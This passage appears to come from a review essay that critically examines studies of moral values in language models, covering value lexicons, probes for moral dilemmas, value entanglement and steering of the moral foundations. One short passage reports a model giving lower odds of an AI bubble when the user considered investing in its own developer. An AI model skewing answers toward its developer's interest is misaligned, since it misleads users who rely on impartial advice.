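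*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dictionary with text from language models. Four collections yielded 1,183 different value words, which Ye and colleagues reduced to 123 by removing overlaps. One collection came from ValueLex, a 2024 project in which Biedma and colleagues asked models directly about their values and obtained 745 distinct words. Ye and colleagues criticise ValueLex because direct questions invite biased answers and because nobody had tested the reliability of its value system, although it supplied more distinct words than any of their other sources.

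They then put 123 advice-seeking questions, one for each value, to 693 "subjects". Each subject was one of 33 instruction-tuned models combined with one of 21 prompts. A language model scored how far the answers supported or opposed each value, and principal component analysis grouped the values into five factors:

| Factor | Values most closely tied to it |
|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork, equality |
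| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure, change |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility, prudence |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity, achievement |
| Rationality | objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic, neutrality |

Risk-taking resembles Schwartz's stimulation, and self-competence resembles his achievement. Rationality has no close counterpart in the human lists. The moral values are less divided than in Moral Foundations Theory. Empathy, equity and teamwork, which suggest the theory's separate foundations of care, fairness and loyalty, all belong to the first factor. Rule-following partly resembles the theory's authority foundation, but it concerns prudence and reliability more than deference to leaders.

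These results don't establish that the models have one broad moral dimension. Twenty of the 21 prompts told the model to answer as an assistant with a particular desire, such as obeying all rules and laws or having an exciting life. These prompts, which Rozen and colleagues had based on Schwartz's values, account for 660 of the 693 subjects, so the opposition between risk-taking and rule-following may largely reflect the instructions. As in that earlier study, the results may also reflect the models' knowledge of people.

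The scoring could create some of the correlations too. If the language model that scores the answers tends to give high equity scores whenever it gives high empathy scores, the two will be correlated regardless of the subjects' actual values. In one of their own checks, Ye and colleagues looked for the 123 values in 512 real conversations and found an average of 47.6 per conversation. This makes the problem more plausible, because a method that detects more than a third of all the values in an average conversation is probably not very discriminating. They interpret the result as evidence that the list is comprehensive.

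The five factors did not fit the data well, though they fit better than Schwartz's values on some measures. On an index for which researchers usually want about .95, the five factors scored .68, compared with .56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and .23 for his ten values. On a common measure of error, they did slightly worse than both. The comparison favoured the five factors, because Ye and colleagues derived them from half of the same data and assigned words to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning.

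Removing the prompts about desires would leave only 33 subjects, too few to group 123 values. Asking one model each question many times in varied everyday contexts would provide more data without telling it what to value.

### Values in real conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used real conversations instead of invented questions. They sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgment than on facts. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written most of the replies, to read each conversation and name the values in Claude's reply. For example, if a user complained about their role at work and Claude suggested reshaping it, the reply might count as valuing "personal agency".

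This produced 3,307 distinct values, with about four mentions per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Huang and colleagues grouped the values into 266 clusters, then 26, then five broad categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions, although few human lists include values such as logical coherence. Huang and colleagues also found an apparent equivalent for every value on Schwartz's list. Their results differ from human lists partly because they count anything that seems to guide a reply as a value. Clarity and thoroughness, for example, are standards for good work, and a reply can meet them while giving immoral advice.

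The five categories are not comparable with the five factors of Ye and colleagues. A factor groups values that vary together across subjects, whereas Huang and colleagues used an algorithm that groups labels by similarity of meaning and requires the researcher to choose the number of groups. Patient autonomy and patient wellbeing could end up in one cluster because both labels concern medicine, even if Claude often has to trade one against the other. Grouping labels by meaning therefore does not show which values depend on each other in the model.

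Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Three quarters of the values appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 123 of them. Filial piety is one of these rare values, perhaps because few users asked about duties to parents. Claude often repeated values that users had expressed, such as authenticity. The values it expressed also varied with the task. For example, healthy boundaries came up in relationship advice, and historical accuracy came up in discussions of controversial events.

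Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels describe the replies reasonably well, but the extraction could still have missed some values. When a model extracts values from replies by its own model family, it may miss assumptions they share, so repeating the extraction with another developer's model would be a useful check.

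Such lists are perhaps most useful as a source of candidates to study inside open models. A researcher could take "epistemic humility" from the conversations, write matched sentences with and without it, and find its direction. If the known foundation directions could not account for that direction, the researcher would have a reason to add epistemic humility to the list of values to study, but would still need to determine whether it is a moral value.

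## What does a model represent when two moral values conflict?

In one of the moral dilemmas Reblitz-Richardson used, a nurse breaks protocol and gives a dying patient an unapproved drug to end the pain, which sets care against authority. A model might represent this story with the same two directions it uses for stories about care alone and authority alone. It might also represent something else, such as the conflict itself. His results suggest that the two directions contribute only a little to the representation, and it is unclear how much of the rest has to do with conflict.

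### Projecting a dilemma onto its two values

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 300 dilemmas for the study, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of the six foundations. Each dilemma came with a neutral sentence of similar length. For each pair of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish the dilemmas from the neutral sentences, giving 15 dilemma directions. He then measured how much of each dilemma direction lies in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations.

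Call the dilemma direction d and the component directions a and b. Since a and b overlap, he first removes the overlap from b and rescales what is left to length 1, which gives b′. The score is then

S = (d·a)² + (d·b′)².

Suppose a model's activations have three numbers, with care at (1, 0, 0), authority at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the dilemma at (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). Subtracting 0.6 times care from authority leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and scaling that to length 1 gives b′ = (0, 1, 0). S is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36, so 36% of the dilemma's squared length lies along care and b′. The other 64% is in the third number, which is zero for both care and authority.

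An equal mix of care and authority would score 1, and so would care minus authority, because squaring removes the sign. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model adds the two values or subtracts one from the other.

| Model | Plane of the dilemma's own foundations | Planes of pairs that share neither foundation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.118 | 0.045 |

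The right-hand column is a better baseline for the left-hand column than the score of a random direction, which would be about 0.001. All the foundation directions share a component, so any moral text should score above 0.001 in any of these planes. The figures come from the layer where each dilemma's own score peaks, which favours the left-hand column. Averaged over all layers of OLMo-2 1B, the scores are 0.091 (left) and 0.039 (right), and the dilemma's own foundations score higher at every layer.

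All six foundation directions together account for 0.109 of a dilemma direction on average, and most of that comes from the two foundations the dilemma was written about.

Dilemmas that share a foundation also have more similar directions. At layer 13, where the difference was largest, their average cosine was 0.273, against 0.196 for dilemmas with no shared foundation. This fits the idea that the model reuses its foundation directions, but shared vocabulary could produce the same result. Dilemmas about authority, for example, presumably mention rules and superiors whatever the other value is. Reblitz-Richardson reports a word-count baseline for his earlier probes but not for the dilemmas.

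### The other 88 percent

Even at the best layer, about 88% of the average dilemma direction in OLMo-2 1B lies outside the plane formed by the directions for its two moral foundations. Reblitz-Richardson reads this part as structure specific to conflict, such as tension or the framing of a trade-off. Elsewhere in the paper, he says it probably reflects style, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the sentences used to find the foundation directions are plain statements.

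Noise could also account for much of it, because each probe had only 16 training pairs. When he resampled the pairs, the new directions had an average cosine above 0.7 with the original in 239 of 240 combinations of dilemma and layer. But resampling overstates stability here, as it does for the foundation probes.

Suppose a dilemma consists only of care and authority. If the measured dilemma direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the true one, and each measured foundation direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its true direction, the score would be roughly 0.7² × 0.8² = 0.31. With cosines of 0.5 and 0.7, it would be 0.12, which matches the reported score. Splitting the 20 pairs in half and comparing the directions from each half would help show which cosines are closer to the truth.

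His own comparison between datasets is another reason to be cautious about the 88%. In OLMo-2 7B, a score of 0.090 means that a dilemma direction has a cosine of about 0.24 with each of its foundations, if it is equally close to both. His directions for the same foundation from two sets of texts were even less alike, with cosines of 0.07 to 0.21. By the same squared measure, at least 95% of the care direction from one dataset lies outside the care direction from the other, but that doesn't show that care is 95% something else. The comparison is rough because the datasets differed in size and the estimation method was different.

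Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The directions for dilemmas with no foundation in common still have an average cosine of 0.196. The six foundation directions make up about 11% of each dilemma direction, so they can contribute at most about 0.11 to that cosine. The rest must come from something the dilemmas share outside the foundations, since independent errors would not produce it. Candidates include tension between values, narrative style and emotional intensity.

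A natural control is a set of stories in which one act violates both values. For example, a nurse might ignore protocol out of laziness, which leaves a patient in pain. Such stories involve both care and authority and can match the dilemmas in style and length, but the two values do not conflict. If the direction for these stories had the same large remainder, the remainder would not represent conflict.

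Reblitz-Richardson also argues that the model represents the tension rather than a judgment already reached, because the two foundations contribute about equally to the part in the plane. His measure of balance averages 0.486, where he takes 0.5 as equal.

This measure assigns any overlap between the foundations to whichever comes first. In the toy model, an equal mix of care and authority has the direction (0.89, 0.45, 0), so care accounts for 80% of its squared length. With the smaller overlaps he found in OLMo, an equal mix would score about 0.6. The measured 0.486 therefore suggests a slight lean towards the foundation listed second.

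Even if the probes responded equally to both values, that would be little evidence of how the model judges between them. The probes were trained to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they detect what the stories are about. A model that always favored care would still have to represent the fact that the nurse broke a rule.

### When two probes disagree

Xu and colleagues looked for conflict between ethical theories by running two probes on the same scenario, one trained on deontology questions and one on utilitarianism questions. If the probes give probabilities p_d and p_u, the conflict score is

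C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|.

The confidence c is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1 for a probability of 0 or 1. If the deontology probe gives 0.9 and the utilitarianism probe gives 0.1, both confidences are 0.8 and the probabilities differ by 0.8, so C = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the second probe gives 0.5 instead, its confidence is 0, so C is 0. C can also be above zero when the probes don't really disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.7 give C = 0.29 × 0.4 ≈ 0.12, although both are above 0.5.

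Xu and colleagues then took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict score and had each model answer each one ten times, at a setting that makes the output fairly random. They used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. Entropy is 0 for ten identical answers, 0.72 for an eight-to-two split, and 1 for an even split.

The correlation between conflict and entropy was 0.36 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so conflict accounts for about 8 to 13% of the variation in entropy. The analysis left out the middle half of the scenarios, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be over the full range.

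The samples for Mistral and Llama also shrank from 200 scenarios to 62 when Xu and colleagues kept only those with valid choices. They report that fewer than 5% of replies lacked a clear choice. Even if one unclear reply in ten was enough to exclude a scenario, about 120 should have remained (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so unclear replies don't seem to explain why so many were lost.

Scenario difficulty, which Xu and colleagues did not control for, could produce the whole correlation. Suppose each probe is right on 95% of easy scenarios and 70% of hard ones, with independent errors. The probes will disagree on about 10% of easy scenarios (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) and 42% of hard ones (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the model's answers also vary more on hard scenarios, disagreement between the probes will correlate with the entropy of its answers even if neither affects the other.

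If difficulty correlated at only 0.6 with both conflict and entropy, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between conflict and entropy, as high as the one in Mistral. Xu and colleagues propose that future work control for how predictable the text is to the model and how narrowly the model prefers one answer.

A more basic problem is that the two probabilities measure different things. One concerns whether a scenario should occur, and the other concerns which of two scenarios is more pleasant, so values of 0.9 and 0.1 do not mean that duty favours an act and welfare opposes it. Whichever part of the benchmark a scenario comes from, at least one probe is being applied to a kind of question it was not trained on, and its confidence often stays high when this makes it wrong. A high conflict score may therefore mean only that one probe has failed.

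### Shifts between theories during reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can also appeal to several ethical theories in turn. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge 1,200 scenarios in four steps: name the issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five theories: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement, contractualism (principles that nobody could reasonably reject) and contractarianism (rules that self-interested people would accept).

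The highest-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time, and only 16 to 18% of answers kept the same one throughout. Utilitarianism scored highest at the third step in all three models. Huang and colleagues note that the instruction to consider multiple perspectives may itself encourage models to weigh costs and benefits.

The word "shift" overstates many of these changes. The leading theory had a median score of 35 points, while an even split would give each theory 20. If one step scores 30 for deontology and 28 for utilitarianism, and the next scores 28 and 30, the study counts a change of theory even though the reasoning may be almost the same.

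The changes are not purely random, however. If Llama had an independent 57% chance of changing theories at each of the three moves in an answer, it would keep one theory in about 8% of answers (0.43³), but it did so in 17.7%. Some scenarios apparently lead a model to keep one theory throughout an answer.

Human and automatic judgments disagree on whether the shifts are justified. GPT-OSS-120B also scored each answer on whether its shifts were justified, and the average was about 0.19 out of 1. Answers with no shifts automatically received a 1 and made up 16 to 18% of the total, so the answers with shifts must have averaged only about 0.01 to 0.03. Human annotators called the shifts logically justified in 94% of 90 judgments, which makes the automatic score hard to trust.

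Huang and colleagues argue that combining theories helps. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, accuracy under the step-by-step prompt was 60.8% when models could use any theory and 53.4% when the prompt prescribed one. The second figure is an average over all five theories, including some that suit a given scenario badly, so the gap reflects the effect of prescribing an arbitrary theory. Consistently using a suitable theory may reduce accuracy less. When models could use any theory, accuracy hardly depended on how often they shifted between theories.

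Models may be easier to persuade when their reasoning shifts between moral theories. Huang and colleagues presented three persuasive messages against each of 40 judgments. Models reported changing their position in 88% of attempts when their reasoning had shifted and 68% when it had not. The reported p-value of 0.015 assumes that the 120 attempts were independent, but each judgment supplied three of them. Difficulty is again a possible confound, because a hard scenario could make a model both draw on more theories and commit less to its answer.

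### Moving a probe to another model

Huang and colleagues also trained probes to predict the five-way division of points from the activation at the end of each step. They measured error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted division matches the scored one exactly. Their baseline was the average division for each step, which does not depend on what the model wrote.

| Model tested | Its own probe | Probe from the other model | Average for the step |
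|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.165 |

Each model's own probe beat the baseline by about a fifth, but a probe from the other model did worse than the baseline, even at the layer where it worked best. Huang and colleagues conclude that the representations are mostly specific to each model. They also suggest that Llama's are more general, because its probe lost less accuracy when applied to Qwen (33%) than Qwen's did when applied to Llama (48%). But the two transferred probes had the same error. The percentages differ only because each transferred probe was compared with the receiving model's own probe, and Llama's own probe was better than Qwen's.

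The probes' failure to transfer is weak evidence that the two models organise ethical theories differently. Both models have activations of 8,192 numbers, so a probe from one will run on the other, but nothing in training makes the 500th number represent the same thing in both. Suppose one model represents duty as (1, 0) and welfare as (0, 1), while another does the reverse. A duty probe from the first would detect welfare in the second, even though the angle between duty and welfare is the same in both models.

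A fairer test would first learn a mapping between the two models' activations from non-moral text, then use that mapping to transfer the probe. Researchers could also skip the transfer and measure the angles between directions within each model, then compare those angles across the two models. The angles do not depend on how the numbers in each model's activations are ordered.

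## Does a model mix moral goodness with other kinds of goodness?

Some models mix moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. They give lower grammar ratings to correct sentences that describe cruel acts, and they undervalue objects mentioned in the same sentence as a cruel act. The strongest recent models make almost none of these errors. This mixing matters because the component that moral directions share could represent good and bad in general, not just moral good and bad.

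In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff tried to separate moral value from hedonic value (how pleasant something is) in GPT-3.5's representations of text. Later, in *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied moral, grammatical and economic value. They call two kinds of value entangled when they overlap more in a model than in human judgments.

### Sentences that vary two values independently

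Cho and colleagues wrote 17 actions (seven good, three neutral and seven bad) in four versions each, with an increasing number of grammatical errors, for 68 sentences in total. One action is "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" in its error-free version and "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" in its worst. On a scale from −10 to 10, people rated the error-free version 8.88 for grammar and 9.05 for morality. They rated the worst version −7.00 for grammar but 8.66 for morality.

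A second set of 68 sentences uses the same actions but varies the price of an irrelevant object. For example, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a Patek Philippe in another.

Every action appears at every level of grammar or price, so the morality of a sentence gives no information about the other value. If a model's ratings of the two values correlate, the correlation must come from the model and not from the texts. Human ratings confirmed that morality and grammar are separate in the texts. Separate groups of 67 people rated each one, and the average ratings correlated at only .05. For the second set, Cho and colleagues used retail prices and collected no human ratings, so we don't know whether people would also value a clock less when it hangs next to a man selling fake cancer medicine.

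### Which models mix them

In the first version of the study, from February 2026, moral and grammatical ratings correlated at .46 in Qwen2.5-7B, .33 in Gemma-2-9B and .58 in GPT-3.5. In four other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation was between .07 and .17, not significantly above the human figure. A later revision covers 34 models. These are ten of them:

| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with human grammar ratings | Price ratings: correlation with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings: correlation with real price |
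|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .56 | .70 | .46 | .31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .45 | .72 | .73 | .30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .37 | .48 | .42 | .29 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .39 | .81 | .89 | .15 |
| Qwen3-14B | .11 | .96 | .76 | .30 |
| Mistral Small 24B | .13 | .92 | .24 | .68 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .09 | .96 | .05 | .89 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .09 | .96 | .46 | .61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .09 | .96 | −.01 | .96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .06 | .98 | .00 | .94 |

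The table only loosely fits the division between open and closed models that Cho and colleagues stress. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, keeps the values separate, while the price ratings from GPT-5.4 Nano, a closed model, partly follow morality. GPT-3.5, the oldest closed model in the study, mixes morality with both grammar and price.

In the most striking example, Qwen2.5-7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water projects. Cho and colleagues present both sentences as perfectly grammatical, but they print the version of the second that has one deliberate error ("retirement saving"). If the printed wording is right, the model rated a flawed sentence about a generous act 13 points higher than a flawless one about a cruel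 act.

A model's values may still affect its other answers even if it does well on this test. *Value Leakage*, which studies practical advice, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of the AI bubble popping when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. Here a preference shifts an answer that should not depend on it, which is a different fault from confusing two kinds of goodness.

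### Why the moral ratings stay accurate

The distortion runs in only one direction. The moral ratings of all 34 models correlated with people's moral ratings at .91 or more, and with their grammar ratings at .09 or less. Bad grammar rarely lowers a good deed's moral rating, and an expensive watch doesn't raise it.

This asymmetry can arise even when two values interfere with each other equally, so it does not by itself show that morality has a special status inside these models. Suppose that moral quality shifts a model's activations along one axis and grammatical quality shifts them along a perpendicular axis. The model reads morality along the direction (0.99, 0.14) and grammar along (0.14, 0.99), so each reading gives the other value the same small weight. Suppose also that the test sentences vary five times as much on the moral axis as on the grammatical one.

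| Reading | Correlation with morality | Correlation with grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 1.00 | .03 |
| Grammar | .58 | .82 |

These figures are close to those for GPT-3.5, although the interference in the example is perfectly symmetrical. Moral differences distort the grammar reading only because they are larger.

The actions in the study differ greatly in morality, from donating a kidney to planning a massacre. The grammatical differences are only a few wrong endings and missing words, and the prices belong to background objects. Moral content may well dominate the activations for such sentences. A researcher could test this explanation by using actions that differ only slightly in morality, such as returning a shopping trolley or leaving it in the car park, and sentences with much worse grammar. If the asymmetry disappeared or reversed, it would be due more to the choice of sentences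 than to morality itself.

### Scoring sentences without a rating question

To look for mixing inside the models, Cho and colleagues computed moral, grammatical and economic directions as the difference in means at the last token. They used 48 new pairs for each direction, such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday" for grammar, or a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg for price. They then scored the test sentences along each direction.

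In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the moral and grammatical scores peaked at .75 in layer 21. There, the grammatical score responded to both grammatical errors and moral content, while the moral score responded only to moral content. The ratings showed the same asymmetry, but here there was no rating question for the model to misread.

The results for price are harder to reconcile with the models' ratings of how valuable objects are, which rise when the objects appear beside good acts. Moral and economic scores correlated positively in some early layers, at .37 in Qwen2.5-7B, .25 in Gemma-2-9B and .33 in Mistral-Small-24B. But in the middle layers the correlations were −.80, −.47 and −.56, so sentences about good acts scored as cheaper. Either later layers reverse the relationship, or the economic direction, which comes from the names of objects, measures something different when applied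 to whole sentences.

A correlation between scores is also weak evidence that a direction represents what its name suggests. In the revised appendix, one table for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shows a strong effect of grammatical errors on the grammatical score (an F statistic of 46.1, where about 1 is expected if there is no effect). Another table for the same layer shows no effect of grammatical errors on that score (0.7) but a large effect of morality. If the second table is right, the "grammar" direction at that layer doesn't represent grammar, and its correlation with morality doesn't show that the model mixes the two values.

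The problem is clearer in two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. For OpenAI's model, Cho and colleagues built the directions from phrases such as "well written" and "ethically depraved". Scores along the grammatical direction correlated at .68 with human moral ratings but at only .14 with human grammar ratings, so the direction apparently captured approval in general. GPT-5.4 Nano's accurate ratings suggest that OpenAI's chat models don't judge grammar this way.

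The mixing is present before instruction tuning. Cho and colleagues suspect that it starts with the word "good", which people use for every kind of value, and that later training on human preferences adds to it because people choose the answer they prefer without giving a reason. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations in layers 16 to 19 were statistically indistinguishable between the base and instruction-tuned versions. In Mistral-Small-24B, the correlation for grammar differed by 1.07 between the two versions at one layer, and the correlation for price by 1.31 at another. A difference above 1 means the correlation was positive in one version and negative in the other, so instruction tuning evidently did more in Mistral than strengthen an existing tendency.

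### Removing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues tested whether moral information interferes with judgments of grammar and price by ablating the moral direction, removing it from one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the correlation between the model's grammar ratings and people's. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from .20 to .55 at the best layer. That correlation was .78 when the model rated the objects on their own, so the ablation recovered about 60% of the drop caused by the moral context. Price ratings improved similarly in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B.

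The intervention improved Qwen's judgments of grammar but worsened its moral judgments. On a separate set of 464 moral scenarios, the correlation between its ratings and human norms fell from .92 to .68, which confirms that the direction matters for moral judgment. As a control, the researchers had the model rate the sizes of animals, and counted a change as significant only if it exceeded the change on that task.

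The main results come from what the study calls double ablation, which subtracts the moral component twice. This reverses the moral information instead of removing it, so a component of 3 becomes −3 instead of 0. It is odd that this helps. Suppose a model's grammar rating equals the true grammatical quality plus half the moral component. Removing the component would leave the true quality, but reversing it leaves the true quality minus half the moral component, which is as distorted as the original rating but in favour of cruel sentences.

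One explanation is that the direction captures only part of the moral information. If it captures half, double ablation reverses that half, which then cancels the other half. Single ablation also improved the grammar ratings, as expected if it removes half the interference. The repair from double ablation would then depend on the two halves happening to balance, and a model with a better moral direction might need a different amount of ablation.

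### Surprise, size and the number of actions

A model could also rate cruel sentences lower because they are unexpected. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and both errors and unusual acts can raise it. Cho and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly moral and grammatical ratings would correlate if all the sentences had the same perplexity. They report a value of .0491 (p < .001).

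This must be a misprint. With 68 sentences, a partial correlation of .0491 would have a p-value of about .69. Their other figures allow a check. The two ratings correlated at .46 (the figure for Qwen2.5-7B), and their correlations with perplexity were −.149 and −.589, so the partial correlation should be

(.46 − .149 × .589) / √((1 − .149²)(1 − .589²)) ≈ .47.

The intended number was probably .491, with a zero added by mistake. This matters because .0491 would mean that surprise explained nearly all of the mixing, while .47 or .491 means it explained none.

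Model size doesn't explain the mixing either. In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation between grammar ratings and human moral ratings was .45 at 7 billion parameters, .33 at 32 billion and .37 at 72 billion. OLMo 3.1 32B mixes price with morality more than almost any other model, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B barely mixes them.

A more serious limitation is that morality varies only between the 17 actions. The 68 sentences are therefore not 68 independent tests of its influence, although the study's statistical analysis assumes they are. Other differences between the good and bad actions, such as vocabulary, could also contribute to its apparent influence.

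The result for Qwen2.5-7B would probably still be significant in a stricter analysis. Grammar explains about 52% of the variation in its grammar ratings (.72²), nearly all of it within actions, which leaves at most about 48% between actions. The correlation across the 17 action averages would then be at least .45/√.48, or about .65, and with 17 data points a correlation of .48 is enough for significance. Weaker correlations, such as .19 for Mistral Large 3, are less secure. Writing more actions would help with this problem, but testing more models on the same sentences would not.

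### The representation or the question?

A model might represent grammar and price accurately but still not rate them when asked to. All the ratings use a scale from −10 to 10, which looks like a scale from bad to good, so a weaker model may instead rate how good the whole sentence is.

The price question makes this especially likely. The model must rate "the sentence" by the value of "the purchasable good involved", but many sentences contain more than one. When a man crashes into his ex-partner's car beside a parked Ferrari, the model could reasonably price the damaged car rather than the Ferrari. In another sentence, it could price either the stolen medication or the briefcase that holds it. The grammar question is much clearer because the model is told to consider the number of errors.

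Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.4 Nano fit this explanation. Both rate grammar almost as people do, yet their price ratings follow morality at .76 and .46. If these models generally could not separate kinds of good, their grammar ratings should also have differed from people's. Qwen2.5-7B is a better candidate for a model that actually mixes kinds of good in its representation, because it also fails on the clear question and its internal scores show the same pattern.

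The ablation results are consistent with both explanations. Removing moral information would improve the ratings whether that information had distorted the model's estimate of grammar or had only affected the number it wrote after estimating grammar correctly. A more informative test would be to ask questions that don't use a rating scale, such as how many errors a sentence contains or what a named watch costs in dollars. If morality still affected the answers, the wording of a rating scale could not explain the effect.

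## Can one value be steered without moving the others?

The methods tested so far probably can't steer one value without moving others to some degree. Adding a direction to a model's activations can raise or lower its scores for care or tradition, but when researchers also measure other values, those usually move too. The largest study of the moral foundations doesn't settle the question, because it reports scores only for the foundation being steered, not for the other four.

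### How hard to push

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a direction v of length 1 and a strength α, and replaces the activation h at some layer with

h′ = h + αv.

A negative α pushes the opposite way. The same α can be gentle in one model and violent in another, because models differ greatly in the length of their activations. Yu and colleagues therefore express the strength of a push as a fraction of the average length at that layer:

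ρ = α / average length.

If activations have an average length of 50, an α of 10 gives a ρ of 0.2, the strongest push in their main experiments. This would turn an activation perpendicular to v by only about 11 degrees, but the push is large compared with the activation's typical component along any one direction. If the length of 50 were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, that component would be 50/√4,096, or about 0.8, and a push of 10 would be more than twelve times as large. This comparison is rough because real activations vary more along some directions than others, but steering may well produce activations that ordinary text never would.

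### Filling in the matrix

A full test steers each value in turn and measures all of them every time. In this invented example, the numbers are changes in score, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Steered value | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 17 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Loyalty | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Authority | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Column mean | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The diagonal (17, 10, 5) contains the intended effects, and the other cells contain transfer between values. Steering loyalty raises care by 5 and authority by only 3, but this gap may reflect how easily each value rises rather than a closer tie between loyalty and care. In this model, care is easy to raise whichever value the researcher steers, and authority is hard to raise. The care direction is also strong and raises every value.

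The researcher removes these general effects by subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each cell and adding back the overall mean. For the effect of loyalty on authority, this gives 3 − 6 − 4 + 6 = −1.

| Steered value | Care | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | −3 | −3 |
| Loyalty | −3 | 4 | −1 |
| Authority | −3 | −1 | 4 |

In the corrected matrix, loyalty is closer to authority (−1) than to care (−3). Steering loyalty still raised care by 5, and the −3 means that this rise was smaller than the general effects would lead us to expect. The corrected matrix shows which values are related, and the original one shows how much each moved.

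### Stay still, or move as people do?

There are two reasonable standards for judging such a matrix. The first is that steering one value should leave the others unchanged. A developer who wants a medical assistant to show more care and the same respect for rules would want every off-diagonal entry to be zero.

The other view is that the remaining values should move as they would in a person. Care and fairness correlate at about .6 in human samples, so when a researcher uses a model to simulate survey respondents, a respondent who values care more should usually value fairness more too. The researcher would then count a rise in fairness as a success, although the developer of the medical assistant might count it as a side effect.

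Human correlations are an unreliable guide to the second standard because they describe how people differ from each other, not what happens when one person changes. For example, taller people weigh more on average, but gaining weight doesn't make a person taller.

The two standards require different steering directions. In the earlier toy model, care was (0.8, 0.6) and loyalty was (0.8, −0.6), with a cosine of 0.28. Subtracting 0.28 times the loyalty direction from the care direction and rescaling the result to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to loyalty. Adding 5 units of this new direction raises the care score by 4.8, compared with 5 for the original care direction, and leaves the loyalty score unchanged.

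On geometry alone, holding even several other foundations still should weaken the push along one foundation's direction only slightly. Suppose six directions all have a cosine of 0.26 with one another, the average that Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-2 1B. Removing one direction's overlap with the other five would keep about 91% of the push along it. The harder problem is that later layers, which turn the activation into an answer, may not compute answers about loyalty from the direction that the researcher found.

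### Steering the moral foundations

Yu and colleagues steered all five foundations in 14 models, seven base and seven instruction-tuned, and measured how the models' expected ratings on the MFQ-2 changed. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the steered foundation's score changed nearly linearly, rising with positive steering and falling with negative steering.

That count may be inflated by how the researchers chose the layer. They tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise among those that passed their test for a straight line. Almost any smooth function looks straight over a small range, so even a meaningless direction might pass at one of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Running the same search with random directions would show how many of the 70 successes to expect by chance.

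Some of the successful steering effects are also tiny. The reported slopes for Mistral-7B are 0.13 for the base version and 2.62 for the instruction-tuned one. At the strongest steering setting, these correspond to changes of about 0.03 and 0.52 points on a five-point scale.

Yu and colleagues report scores only for the foundation being steered, so we have the diagonal of the matrix and none of the other cells. Adding the care direction may also have raised loyalty, since directions that contrast foundations with breaches of convention probably share a component. It may also have made the models agree more readily with every statement. The reported rise in the care score is consistent with either effect. Scoring all five foundations in every run would fill the 280 missing cells.

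Yu and colleagues also steered four of the models with sparse features. For each foundation, they added up the ten features closest to its direction and rescaled the sum to length 1. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and foundation, steering with this sum moved the score more than steering with the whole direction did. They conclude that the features they interpreted are "functional causal handles" on the models' behaviour.

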